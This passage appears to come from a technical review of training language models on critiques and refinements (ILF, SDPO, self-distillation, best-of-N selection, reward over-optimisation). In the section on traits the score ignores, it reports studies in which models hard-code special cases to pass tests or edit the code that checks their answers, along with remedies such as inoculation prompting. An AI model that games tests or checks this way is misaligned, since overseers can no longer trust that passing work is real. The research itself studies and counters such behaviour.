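The gains on puzzles are far too large to be due to chance, but self-distillation leads GRPO by only 2.2 points on MATH500 and by about one problem on AIME. Song and colleagues suggest that feedback helps most when the test problems closely resemble the training problems, as they do for the puzzles and stories. They also say that giving GRPO a second attempt with feedback does little to improve first attempts, but on Binary Matrix the first-attempt score rose from 12.5% to 95.0%.

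Two features of the set-up make the comparison with GRPO less direct. The critic is about 30 times the size of the learner, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge. The self-distillation method also includes ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, so its results don't come from refinements alone. But the content of the critiques clearly matters, because self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a statement of only whether the answer was correct.

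Imitating only the correct refinements also did worse than self-distillation on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. It did worse even than the version with the flawed GRPO baseline. Song and colleagues attribute this to the missing baseline, without which incorrect refinements have no influence. But subtracting the first attempts' reward also gives more weight to problems that the policy usually fails, and the loss of that weighting could be another cause. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. It also doesn't test ILF as published, because the imitation was an extra term added to reinforcement learning.

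### Rescoring the policy's own text

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), described in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), avoids importance weights by never training on refinements. It uses the critique only to change how a teacher scores outputs the policy has already generated.

1. The policy writes several answers to a problem.
2. The environment returns feedback on each, such as an error message. If another answer to the same problem was right, it becomes part of the feedback on the failed ones.
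3. The same network reads the problem, the feedback and the policy's answer, and gives its probabilities for the next token at each position.
4. The policy, which doesn't see the feedback, moves its own probabilities towards the teacher's.

In one example, the task is to produce the numbers from 1 to n, the policy writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is to leave out n. If the policy gave the token that begins `+ 1` a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.2, that token gets a credit of log(0.2/0.9), or about −1.5. Earlier tokens to which both give similar probabilities get a credit near zero. GRPO, in contrast, gives every token of a failed answer the same negative credit.

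The basic loss is the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the teacher at each token, averaged over the policy's own answers. In practice Hübotter and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically, because it made training more stable. Their results are therefore evidence for rescoring and not for reverse KL in particular. SDPO has no selection step, and reward enters only through the feedback, so the target is whatever the teacher believes. The researchers accept that this biases the update relative to maximising reward, in exchange for lower variance. (Variational Policy Distillation, described earlier, adds reward by training the teacher.)

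They also ran the closest available comparison with ILF. They let the critique-conditioned teacher write new answers, kept the successful ones, and fine-tuned the policy on them. The table gives accuracy on 131 LiveCodeBench programming problems and average scores on tests unrelated to the training.

| Method, starting from Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench | Unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.9% | 43.5 |
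| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful rewrites | 42.7% | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4 |

Imitating rewrites did slightly better than GRPO, but SDPO beat imitation by 6.1 points, or eight problems. Imitation also needed twice as many generated answers. An improving teacher doesn't explain the gap. SDPO's teacher normally improves along with the policy, while the rewrites all came from the initial model, but SDPO also reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start.

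The scores on unrelated tests fell most after imitation and least after SDPO, though the differences are small. The common summary about forward KL would suggest the opposite. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers an explanation. Forward KL makes the policy cover the training data, which may take probability away from old skills that the data doesn't contain. A policy that trains on its own outputs can shift the ones relevant to the new task without changing the rest.

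SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback. It did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but its advantage grew with model size. Its accuracy was also higher when the teacher's prompt left out the policy's original answer (48.3%) than when the prompt included it (44.5%). New solutions written by the teacher got the same test result as the original 30% of the time when the prompt included the original, and 10% of the time when it didn't. ILF's refiner is always given the first attempt, so it may also tend to repeat mistakes.

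Rewriting seems to have a clear advantage on problems that the policy never solves, because a refiner can supply a complete correct answer. But rescoring can also make progress on them, because it can use feedback on failed attempts. On programming problems that the starting model solved less than 3% of the time in 64 attempts, repeated SDPO updates found solutions in a third as many attempts as plain sampling needed.

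### What a scoring teacher needs to see

Later studies from 2026 suggest that a teacher's scores are useful only if its prompt identifies the mistake. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) marked the sentences that contained errors in a set of wrong answers. They then compared how the teacher's probabilities changed just after the first error with how they changed in earlier, error-free sentences of the same answer. A useful teacher should change its probabilities more at the error (a positive "location" score) and make the policy's wrong text less likely (a negative "correction" score). The table gives both scores, in standard deviations, for Qwen3-1.7B as policy and teacher.

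| Added to the teacher's prompt | Logic puzzles: location, correction | Easier mathematics: location, correction | Harder mathematics: location, correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17, +0.11 | +0.14, −0.14 | +0.07, +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75, −0.62 | +0.99, −0.90 | +0.78, −0.54 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16, −0.07 | +0.25, −0.14 | +0.18, −0.07 |

When given the reference solution, the teacher barely responded to errors, and on the harder mathematics it assigned the wrong text a higher probability. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding a mistake requires searching through the answer, which a model can do by writing a critique but not by scoring tokens. The GPT-5.2 critiques only partly support this, because GPT-5.2 is much stronger than the teacher. The model's own critiques are a fairer test. At this size they gave weak signals, and on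 the easier mathematics they led to no better correction than the reference solution. With a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the location scores for its own critiques rose to between 0.40 and 0.54.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained policies with both kinds of prompt. A 32-billion-parameter critic reviewed each answer from Qwen3-1.7B, copying the right steps and correcting the wrong ones. Average accuracy was 35.8% with these critiques, 30.6% with reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and the researchers used the same problems to pick each method's best checkpoint, so the 5-point lead over reference solutions is weak evidence that critiques work better. They used forward KL on the policy's own answers, which shows that forward KL doesn't require text from a refiner. Their critiques are nearly refinements,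 since they contain a corrected version of the answer, but the policy learns from the critique's effect on the teacher's scores instead of copying the corrected text.

A good critique can't help at every position in an answer, because a teacher scoring a wrong solution has to continue from the solution's mistakes. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured this by having a separate, larger teacher finish wrong solutions to problems it could usually solve. The teacher's accuracy was 82% when it started from the beginning and 29% when it started near the end, where half of its failures ended in the policy's own wrong answer. Yet when asked to list errors, the teacher was right about three-quarters of the time, wherever the solution stopped.

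In the paper's method, CriticOPD, the teacher writes a critique, and the policy reads it and rewrites its solution from the last error onwards. The teacher then scores the new ending with the critique in view, and the policy learns from those scores without seeing the critique. Qwen3-1.7B trained this way averaged 54.7% accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.1% when the teacher scored the original solutions. The next table shows the effect of changing one part of the method at a time. Differences below about 0.5 points could be noise.

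| Change to CriticOPD | Effect on average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The teacher writes the new ending | −0.66 |
| The teacher scores the ending without the feedback | −1.19 |
| Feedback contains the critique but no reference answer | −0.85 |
| Feedback contains the reference answer but no critique | −5.90 |
| Generic feedback replaces both | −1.46 |

Who wrote the new ending made little difference, so this experiment gives only slight support to the idea that training text should come from the policy. The critique mattered much more. Giving only the reference answer worked worse than generic feedback, probably because the policy learned to state the answer without deriving it, as in some of the experiments with hints. The policy writes the ending with the critique in view but trains without it, and CriticOPD leaves out the importance weight that would correct for this. The paper acknowledges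 that the update is therefore not an unbiased gradient of its loss.

Feedback from an environment can be harder to use than a critique. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that use tools and write code, using whatever followed each action, such as a tool's output, as feedback. With Qwen3-8B, SDPO scored 2.3 points below GRPO on customer-service tasks and about 7 points below it on AppWorld, which tests tasks across several apps. When the model was also trained to predict the feedback, it scored 4.1 and 3.6 points above GRPO, without using rewards. Song and colleagues also got their best puzzle results from predicting critiques. Neither the direction of the divergence nor the choice of samples accounts for the gain from prediction, because the prediction task trains the model on the feedback itself.

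## What goes wrong when refinements come from the wrong distribution?

A policy trained on refinements can't learn an answer that the refiner never writes, and it copies any trait of the refinements that the selection score doesn't measure. It also learns to state information that was available only in the critique. These failures follow from the formula for the fitted distribution, q · exp(R/T), and researchers have found evidence of each, though mostly in methods related to ILF rather than in ILF itself. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't explain why a critique meant for some prompts can change the policy's answers to others.

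### Answers the refiner never writes

An output that the refiner never writes has zero probability in the fitted distribution, and whole prompts can drop out too. Suppose a share a of the refiner's outputs for some prompt pass selection. The chance that N refinements include at least one that passes is

1 − (1 − a)^N

If each refinement passes independently with probability a, the chance that at least one of thirty passes is 96% when a is 0.1 but only 3% when a is 0.001. A prompt with no passing refinement adds nothing to the loss, so the policy trains mostly on prompts that the refiner is likely to refine successfully.

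In the code study, an average of 19% of the refiner's programs passed the tests. If each program had had a 19% chance of passing on every task, thirty refinements per task would have fixed 99.8% of the tasks, but Chen and colleagues obtained a passing program for only 61%. The refiner must therefore have fixed some tasks often and others almost never. The share of repaired tasks rose from 47% with ten refinements to 61% with thirty, so sampling more would probably fix some of the rest, though each additional task would take more samples.

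Other tasks had dropped out earlier, during annotation. CodeGen-Mono failed every attempt at about 321 of the 974 tasks, but annotation produced only 195 usable examples. Chen and colleagues discarded the rest because the critique was wrong, the annotator's repair failed or the repair changed too much of the program. The refiner also did worse when a critique addressed more bugs. Programs with several bugs were therefore the most likely to be missing from the policy's training data.

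As a remedy, Chen and colleagues suggest breaking a critique into steps and having the refiner apply them one at a time. Fine-tuning the refiner also helped, raising its success rate from 2% to 19%.

A model that writes its own critiques needs to be able to find its mistakes, and small models are bad at this. Maniparambil and colleagues asked three models to quote the faulty sentences in wrong answers by Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.2 quoted something within five sentences of a real error in 57% to 67% of the answers, depending on the task, compared with 22% to 27% for Qwen3-8B and 18% to 21% for Qwen3-1.7B itself. All three were given a correct solution, and even a random guess would sometimes land within five sentences of an error. Qwen3-1.7B did poorly partly because about a third of its quotations didn't match the text.

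A weak model can learn from rewards instead. Hübotter and colleagues found that adding GRPO's reward signal to self-distillation clearly helped Qwen3-0.6B, their smallest Qwen3 model, but slightly hurt Qwen3-8B. Showing the teacher the policy's original answer, which lowered accuracy in the experiments described earlier, also made the policy's outputs less varied. Their average entropy was 0.23, compared with 0.38 when the teacher saw only the feedback and a correct solution. ILF's refinements may be less varied for the same reason.

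Critiques can still help a model reach answers that plain sampling misses. Maniparambil and colleagues took 19 hard mathematics problems that a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had failed to solve in eight attempts. They cut its wrong solutions at the first sentence the critique had flagged, inserted the critique, and let the model continue. It reached the right answer 9.3% of the time, compared with 4.3% when they cut the solutions at a fixed depth and inserted only a cue to reconsider. Because the cut points also differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critique. The critic had also seen the correct solution, so the result is stronger evidence for critiques written with that knowledge than for unaided self-correction.

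If the refiner occasionally writes a good answer, selection can favour it. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, Barnes (2026) used a 120-billion-parameter model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. From 64 attempts at each task, Barnes discarded the incorrect kernels and picked the one to which the model had assigned the lowest probability. The chosen kernel was faster than the reference program in 80% of cases, compared with 50% for the most probable kernel and 59% for a random pick. Picking the least probable kernel is a crude version of the importance weight that ILF drops, since it favours outputs with a low q.

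The evidence is thin, because it covers five tasks with two runs each. The method helped mainly on tasks where the model had produced varied solutions. It also can't select a correct solution when the model has produced none, and on one task all 64 kernels were incorrect.

### Facts that only the critique contained

Suppose ten prompts each ask when the library in a different small town opened. The policy has no information about any of these towns, so it treats the prompts alike and answers "I'm not sure" every time. The critic looks up each date and gives it to the refiner, which writes ten confident, correct answers, each with a different year.

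If the policy can't tell the towns apart, it has to give the same distribution of answers to all ten prompts. The best fit is the average of the ten refinements, which gives each year a probability of 0.1. The trained policy therefore names one of the ten years and is right a tenth of the time. Its answers express no uncertainty, because none of the refinements do.

The policy is still uncertain, but it now spreads its probability over ten possible years instead of saying it is unsure, so a user who reads a single answer can't see the uncertainty. If a correct year earns a reward of 1, an honest "I'm not sure" earns 0.3 and a wrong year earns 0, training has lowered the average reward from 0.3 to 0.1. Selecting refinements by reward can't prevent this, because every refinement is correct and gets the full reward.

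A large network could avoid the problem on the training prompts by memorising each town's year. The damage would then appear on the eleventh town, where the policy has learned to name a year but has not memorised the right one.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a general version of this result for a teacher that is given hidden information. Under forward KL, the best policy at each token is the average of the teacher's distributions over the possible values of that information. The remaining loss equals the *conditional mutual information* between the teacher's next token and the hidden information, which measures how much the token reveals about what the teacher was given. In the library example this loss is log 10, or 2.30, and training cannot reduce it. The proof also shows that the policy's entropy must be at least as high as the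 teacher's average entropy. In the example, the teacher's entropy is zero and the policy's is 2.30.

Reverse KL gives a somewhat more cautious policy than forward KL. Suppose a teacher given the date assigns probability 0.77 to the right year, 0.02 to each of the other nine years, and 0.05 to "I'm not sure". The forward KL fit keeps "I'm not sure" at 0.05. The reverse KL fit is proportional to the geometric mean of the ten teachers' distributions, which favours answers that no teacher gives a very low probability, so "I'm not sure" rises to 0.15. This is still far below its probability of 1 under the starting policy.

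Hidden information that only chooses between equally good answers does no harm when the teacher writes the answers, but it can stop the policy from learning when the teacher scores the policy's answers. *PAST* (2026) gives an example in which the policy must write a string of identical bits, either all 0s or all 1s. The untrained policy picks every bit at random, so with ten bits it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher sees the last bit of the policy's string and recommends that bit at every position. A teacher that wrote its own strings this way would always succeed. But when it scores the policy's string, the recommended bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given the bits so far, so the recommendations cancel on average and the policy learns nothing.

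Fine-tuning on this teacher's strings would solve the problem. Half of them would be all 0s and half all 1s, so the policy would learn to pick the first bit at random and then repeat it. ILF has an advantage over rescoring here because a complete refinement shows how its parts fit together. It doesn't have that advantage in the library example, since no single year is right for all ten towns.

### Hints that leak into the policy

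The policy can also learn to write as though it could see the hidden information. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 725 competition problems. Giving the model extra information in any of three formats made it much better at solving the problems. But a policy that was distilled from such a teacher and saw only the questions wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when it had not been given one. A refiner could similarly write "as the feedback points out", and a test that checks only the final answer would not detect such phrases.

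*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) traces this leakage to the part of the loss that training can't remove. Each training example pushes the policy towards its own hidden solution. Early on, the examples mostly push in a shared and useful direction. According to *DemoPSD* (2026), as the policy approaches the teacher's average, the part of the push specific to each example dominates, and the policy begins to memorise which solution belongs to which question. ILF seems vulnerable to this too, because it stores only one refinement per prompt and so never trains the policy on the average over several critiques.

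A teacher that benefits greatly from hidden information may still teach badly. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of hidden information on three tests of AI agents, with three policies. The teacher's gain from the information did not reliably predict how much the policy improved. A better predictor was whether the information changed the teacher's probabilities more at the policy's mistakes than elsewhere. Researchers can measure this before training, so they could use it to choose between types of critique.

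Another remedy is to let the teacher adapt to the policy. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the two together in one network, on text the teacher writes. This should favour teachers whose answers the policy can reproduce without the hidden information. For ILF, a simpler precaution would be to drop refinements containing facts that the policy fails to produce in many attempts. But this would also remove many refinements that extend what the policy can do, which are the reason for collecting critiques.

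### Lost expressions of uncertainty

Refinements written with hidden information can leave out expressions of doubt that the policy still needs. A writer who has seen the solution has little reason to write "wait" or "let me check", but one who hasn't may need these checks to catch mistakes.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how often a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model expressed doubt with and without a full solution in view. They used 100 mathematics problems that the model solved only some of the time, and counted ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". Without the solution, the model averaged 182.5 of these words per answer and was right 30% of the time. With it, the model averaged 8.8 and was right 98% of the time. The answers were also much shorter, but that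 explains only part of the drop, because the doubt words also fell from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either with or without seeing a solution. The table shows percentage accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
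| Correct answers written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The experiment closely resembles ILF, except that the model sees a solution instead of a critique. Every training answer was correct, yet accuracy fell by more than half on both AIME tests. The formal reading explains this drop if the reward measures only correctness, because the policy then copies the confident style of the model that saw the solution along with its answers.

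Length is a possible confounder, because the helped answers averaged about 2,000 tokens and the others about 12,000. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives more direct evidence about wording. It fine-tuned five models on 800 of their own correct answers, written with expressions of uncertainty suppressed, and all five did worse on AIME 2024. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, a drop of 11 problems out of 30.

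Rescoring the policy's own text doesn't avoid the problem. When Kim and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model using SDPO with a full solution, its AIME 2024 accuracy fell by about 40% in relative terms, while GRPO raised it slightly. Accuracy fell less when they removed the reasoning from the solution and kept only the final write-up. This may help explain why self-distillation collapsed on mathematics in the experiments described earlier.

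Some expressions of doubt are useless, however. Hübotter and colleagues print two answers to a chemistry question from models trained on the same data. The GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times in 5,549 tokens, wrote that it was going in circles, and chose the wrong option. The SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between subjects to how varied the tasks are. If the test questions resemble the training questions, the policy can learn to answer them directly. Mathematics problems vary more, so the policy has to detect when an approach is failing.

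The starting model also matters. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes results in which hidden information lowered accuracy by up to a relative 17% in models trained to reason at length, but helped ordinary instruction-tuned models. The models in the 2023 ILF studies didn't reason before answering, so those studies couldn't have detected this kind of damage.

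### Traits that the score ignores

Split each output into the part that the score looks at, u, and everything else, v. If the reward depends only on u, the fitted distribution is

fitted(u, v) proportional to q(u, v) · exp(R(u)/T)

For any fixed u, the reward factor doesn't depend on v, so fitted(v | u) = q(v | u), just as summaries C and D kept the refiner's ratio at every temperature. Selection changes how often each u appears, but the policy copies the distribution of v given u from the refiner. For example, suppose the score depends only on whether a summary includes the post's question. If 70% of the refiner's summaries with the question begin "The poster asks", then 70% of the trained policy's summaries with the question will too, even if the untrained policy almost never wrote that.

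Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, studied an undesirable trait, *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems whose prompts listed several test cases, one of them wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which they counted as reward hacking.

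1. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. It did so 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones, checking the final set by hand.
3. They removed the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the honest answers.
4. They measured how often it hacked on new problems of the same kind.

Hacking increased, even though the training data contained no hacks. The same procedure reduced hacking when the instruction stayed in the training prompts. Training on honest answers with the instruction removed produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on answers that were all hacks.

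The explanation seems to be the reasoning before each program, which the filter ignored. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. One text described a possible workaround for the wrong test, then a decision to implement the correct logic first.

The formula predicts only part of this result. It predicts that a policy that matched the training data perfectly would copy the reasoning about tests, because the score does not depend on it, but would always write an honest program, because no hack passed the filter. The actual policy apparently learned to think about the tests more readily than it learned to resist hacking them. This is a failure of generalisation, which the formula does not account for.

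Visible reasoning may not be the only cause. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up another model's traits from data that show no sign of them. This is expected to work only when the two models have the same starting point, so Azarbal and colleagues tested for it by training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it, so the visible reasoning must account for some of the effect. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may also contribute. That would be a concern for ILF because the refiner and the policy are often copies of the same model, as in the code study, and no filter on the text could remove a trait that the text doesn't show.

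Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this setting and a multiple-choice version of it. They don't think the effect explains why leading models hack today.

The experiment also suggests a remedy, because the training prompt affects what the policy learns from an answer. If an instruction that explains a trait stays in the prompt, the policy can learn to show the trait only when the instruction is present. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used this idea, called *inoculation prompting*, on arithmetic puzzles in which a model can cheat by changing the code that checks its answer. The training prompt included the hint "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." Two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the hint. When the researchers removed it after training, the cheating nearly stopped.

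*Recontextualisation*, as Azarbal describes it, reverses the setup of the hacking experiment. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under one that tolerates it. In ILF, the refiner could likewise work under stricter instructions than the policy's training prompt contains. The training prompt must still omit the critique, or the policy would learn to produce the improvement only when given one.

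### Critiques that spread to other prompts

ILF's loss is a sum over prompts, and in the formal reading each prompt has its own best distribution, independent of the others. The reading therefore does not cover prompts outside the training set. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a correction that is right for one prompt can change the policy's answers to others.

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky et al., 2024) studied this with 100 pieces of feedback that each apply only in certain situations. One is to answer specific Python questions with only a code snippet. It applies to a request for a queue class, but not to a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing, or to an unrelated question about the Haitian revolution. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered prompts where the feedback applied and then revised its answers to follow it. Fine-tuning on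 these revisions is essentially ILF without selection, with one critique shared by many prompts.

In the table, the first score shows how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, with 1 as the maximum. The second shows how much its behaviour changed where the feedback didn't apply, so lower is better.

| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
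| Feedback kept in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference training on revised and original answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Fine-tuning on revisions improved behaviour where the feedback applied, but it also changed behaviour elsewhere by more than half as much. Keeping the feedback in the prompt did worse in this respect, even though the prompt included an instruction to use it only where relevant. The score for changes elsewhere may slightly overstate the problem. It averages absolute differences, so random variation between two answers from an unchanged model could also raise it.

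Also training on the model's original answers to unrelated prompts halved the unwanted change but reduced the improvement by about a fifth. Stephan and colleagues' method, C3PO, achieves a better tradeoff. It trains the model to prefer each revised answer to the original where the feedback applies, and to reproduce its original answers elsewhere. Half of those other prompts are unrelated to the feedback. The rest resemble prompts where it applies, and they teach the model when not to apply the feedback.

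The preference part of C3PO did badly when used alone, which the mathematics does not predict. Stephan and colleagues show that, depending on a setting, the ideal policy for their preference pairs is either the distribution of revised answers or a reweighted version of it. Neither policy involves any change on prompts outside the feedback's scope, yet behaviour changed more on those prompts than on the ones within it.

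Holding the model too tightly to its old behaviour can also make it worse at following feedback. When Stephan and colleagues trained it to match the original model's full token probabilities on prompts where the feedback didn't apply, instead of just imitating sampled answers, it followed the feedback much less well where it should have.

ILF's critiques usually concern a single output, which may limit how far their effects generalize, but many similar critiques can together change the policy's behavior more broadly. If many repairs in a code dataset filter out negative numbers, the policy may start doing so in functions where negative numbers are valid. Adding the policy's own successes to the training data, as suggested earlier, would provide counterexamples. The most useful ones would be functions that resemble the repaired ones but need to keep negative numbers.

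## What goes wrong when the selection score is mistaken?

Training on selected refinements moves the policy towards whatever the selection score rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. ILF's score for summaries measured how well a rewrite followed the critique, and the refinements it picked were only slightly better than ones chosen at random. Choosing the best of five refinements limits the harm from rare flaws in the score, because it can't make any refinement more than five times as common. It doesn't protect against common flaws, as when a wrong critique misleads the refiner every time, and the limit rises if training runs for several rounds.

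### A wrong critique, faithfully followed

Suppose a Reddit user writes that a cousin broke a window in their flat, and asks whether to tell the landlord before moving out. The annotator misreads the post and criticises an accurate summary for not saying that the landlord broke the window. The refiner writes two versions, and the judge scores how well each one incorporates the critique. (The scores are invented.)

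| Refinement | True to the post? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord broke a window in my flat. Should I mention it before I move out? | No | 0.95 |
| My cousin broke a window in my flat. Should I tell the landlord before I move out? | Yes | 0.10 |

ILF keeps the false summary. Averaging over five wordings of the judge's question doesn't help, because the critique is the same in all five. Drawing more refinements could make things worse, since it raises the chance that one of them follows the bad advice perfectly.

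The effect on the policy depends on whether the annotators' mistakes have a pattern. A few isolated misreadings mostly add noise, because the policy can't predict them from the post. But if annotators regularly ask for something the summaries shouldn't contain, such as advice to the poster, the policy will learn to add it.

A score that compares the refinement with the post could detect the false summary. Scheurer and colleagues had such a score from the reward model they trained on comparisons, which rates a summary without using a critique. They tested the model for ranking refinements but didn't use it to build the training set.

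### How good was the score in 2023?

Scheurer and colleagues compared selection methods by having evaluators rank the refinements of 200 summaries. The table shows how often each method's pick beat a randomly chosen refinement, with standard errors of about 3 points.

| Method of choosing among five refinements | Win rate over a random choice |
|---|---|
| Text embedding closest to the critique's | 48.3% |
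| Yes/no question, each wording separately | 50.0% to 58.0% |
| Yes/no question, averaged over five wordings (used in ILF) | 56.0% |
| GPT-3 reward model, trained on 5,000 comparisons | 61.8% |
| OPT reward model (13 billion parameters), trained on the same comparisons | 63.3% |
| Longest refinement | 65.0% |

ILF's score beat chance by two standard errors, so it probably carried some information, but not much. Even an excellent method would fall well short of 100%, because two annotators comparing the same pair of summaries agreed only 70% of the time.

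The longest refinement did well because it was more likely to include important information missing from the first attempt. Annotators classed 77% of their critiques as about coverage, meaning that the summary left out something important, and only 16% as about accuracy. The first attempts averaged 29 tokens, while the annotators' own summaries averaged 41 and the limit was 48, so most summaries had room for the missing information.

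Evaluators may also prefer longer summaries. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, but a comparison between refinements of equal length could. Neither reward model beat a rule that ignores what the summary says, so without that comparison, it is unclear how much the models learned beyond length.

Length also worked as a score partly because of the 48-token limit. Without one, choosing the longest of many refinements would reward padding.

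### How far selection moves the distribution

The earlier limit on how far best-of-N can move a distribution is exact when no two outputs have the same score. Let u be the share of the refiner's outputs that score below a given output. For a random output, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N, all N draws must fall at or below u, so u has density N · u^(N − 1). The KL divergence from the best-of-N distribution to the original one is then

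∫ N · u^(N − 1) · log( N · u^(N − 1) ) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper limit when outputs can tie or repeat, as texts can. In the example with four summaries, choosing the best of five moves the distribution by 0.57 nats (units of natural logarithm), below the limit of 0.81.

| Draws, N | Limit in nats | Most that selection can multiply an output's probability by |
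|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 5 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 30 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 60,000 |

The last column follows from a simpler argument. Best-of-N can return an output only if it appears among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability on a single draw. A refinement that the refiner writes once in a thousand attempts can therefore make up at most 0.5% of the outputs selected from batches of five.

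*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a limit of N − 1 − log N when the arguments are reversed. This is 2.4 nats for five draws and 58.8 for 64. It grows this quickly because best-of-N makes low-scoring outputs extremely rare. Both limits apply to the distance from the refiner and don't include the distance between the refiner and the policy.

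### When a higher score means a worse output

Selecting strongly on an imperfect score can lower the quality that the score is meant to measure. This is called *over-optimisation*. Suppose that 1% of refinements contain a phrase such as "this version fixes the problem", which makes the judge certain that they incorporate the critique. These refinements score 1, but their quality is 0. The quality of the rest is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their score equals their quality. The last five rows of the table assume unlimited draws.

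| Selection rule | Worthless share | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random refinement | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Best of 5 | 5% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Best of 64 | 47% | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Best of 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Reward tilting, T = 0.1 | 9% | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Reward tilting, T = 0.01 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Reward tilting, T → 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random pick from the top 20% | 5% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
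| Random pick from the top 2% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With more draws, the average score rises, but average quality peaks at about ten draws and then falls to zero. As T approaches zero, the target contains only the highest-scoring outputs, which here are all worthless.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller models to predict its preferences, then used them to choose the best of up to 60,000 outputs. The larger model's score, which they called the gold score, followed the curve

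gold score = d · (α − β · d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The gold score is zero for the starting policy, peaks at d = α / 2β, and falls back to zero at d = α / β, where α and β depend on the smaller model. Larger models and more training comparisons both gave better gold scores.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must involve some kind of error other than random noise in the score. If the score were quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher scores would still raise quality, though by less than the score suggests. If quality and noise varied equally, half the apparent gain would be real. The other error could be a flaw concentrated among the highest scores, like the phrase in the example.

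How hard one can safely select depends on the data behind the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in true reward, proportional to

√( min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL divergence allowed in selection, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the human judge. Because of the logarithm, doubling the useful K requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

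With the 5,000 comparisons in the summarisation study, the logarithm is 9.2 if every response is relevant to every prompt, but 2.4 if one in a thousand is. Best-of-64's 3.17 nats fall between these values, so we can't tell from the theory whether selection in that experiment was too strong. ILF's score used no comparisons, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it directly.

### Softer selection

Raising the temperature weakens selection but doesn't correct the score. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a stronger KL penalty, which corresponds to a higher temperature, had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

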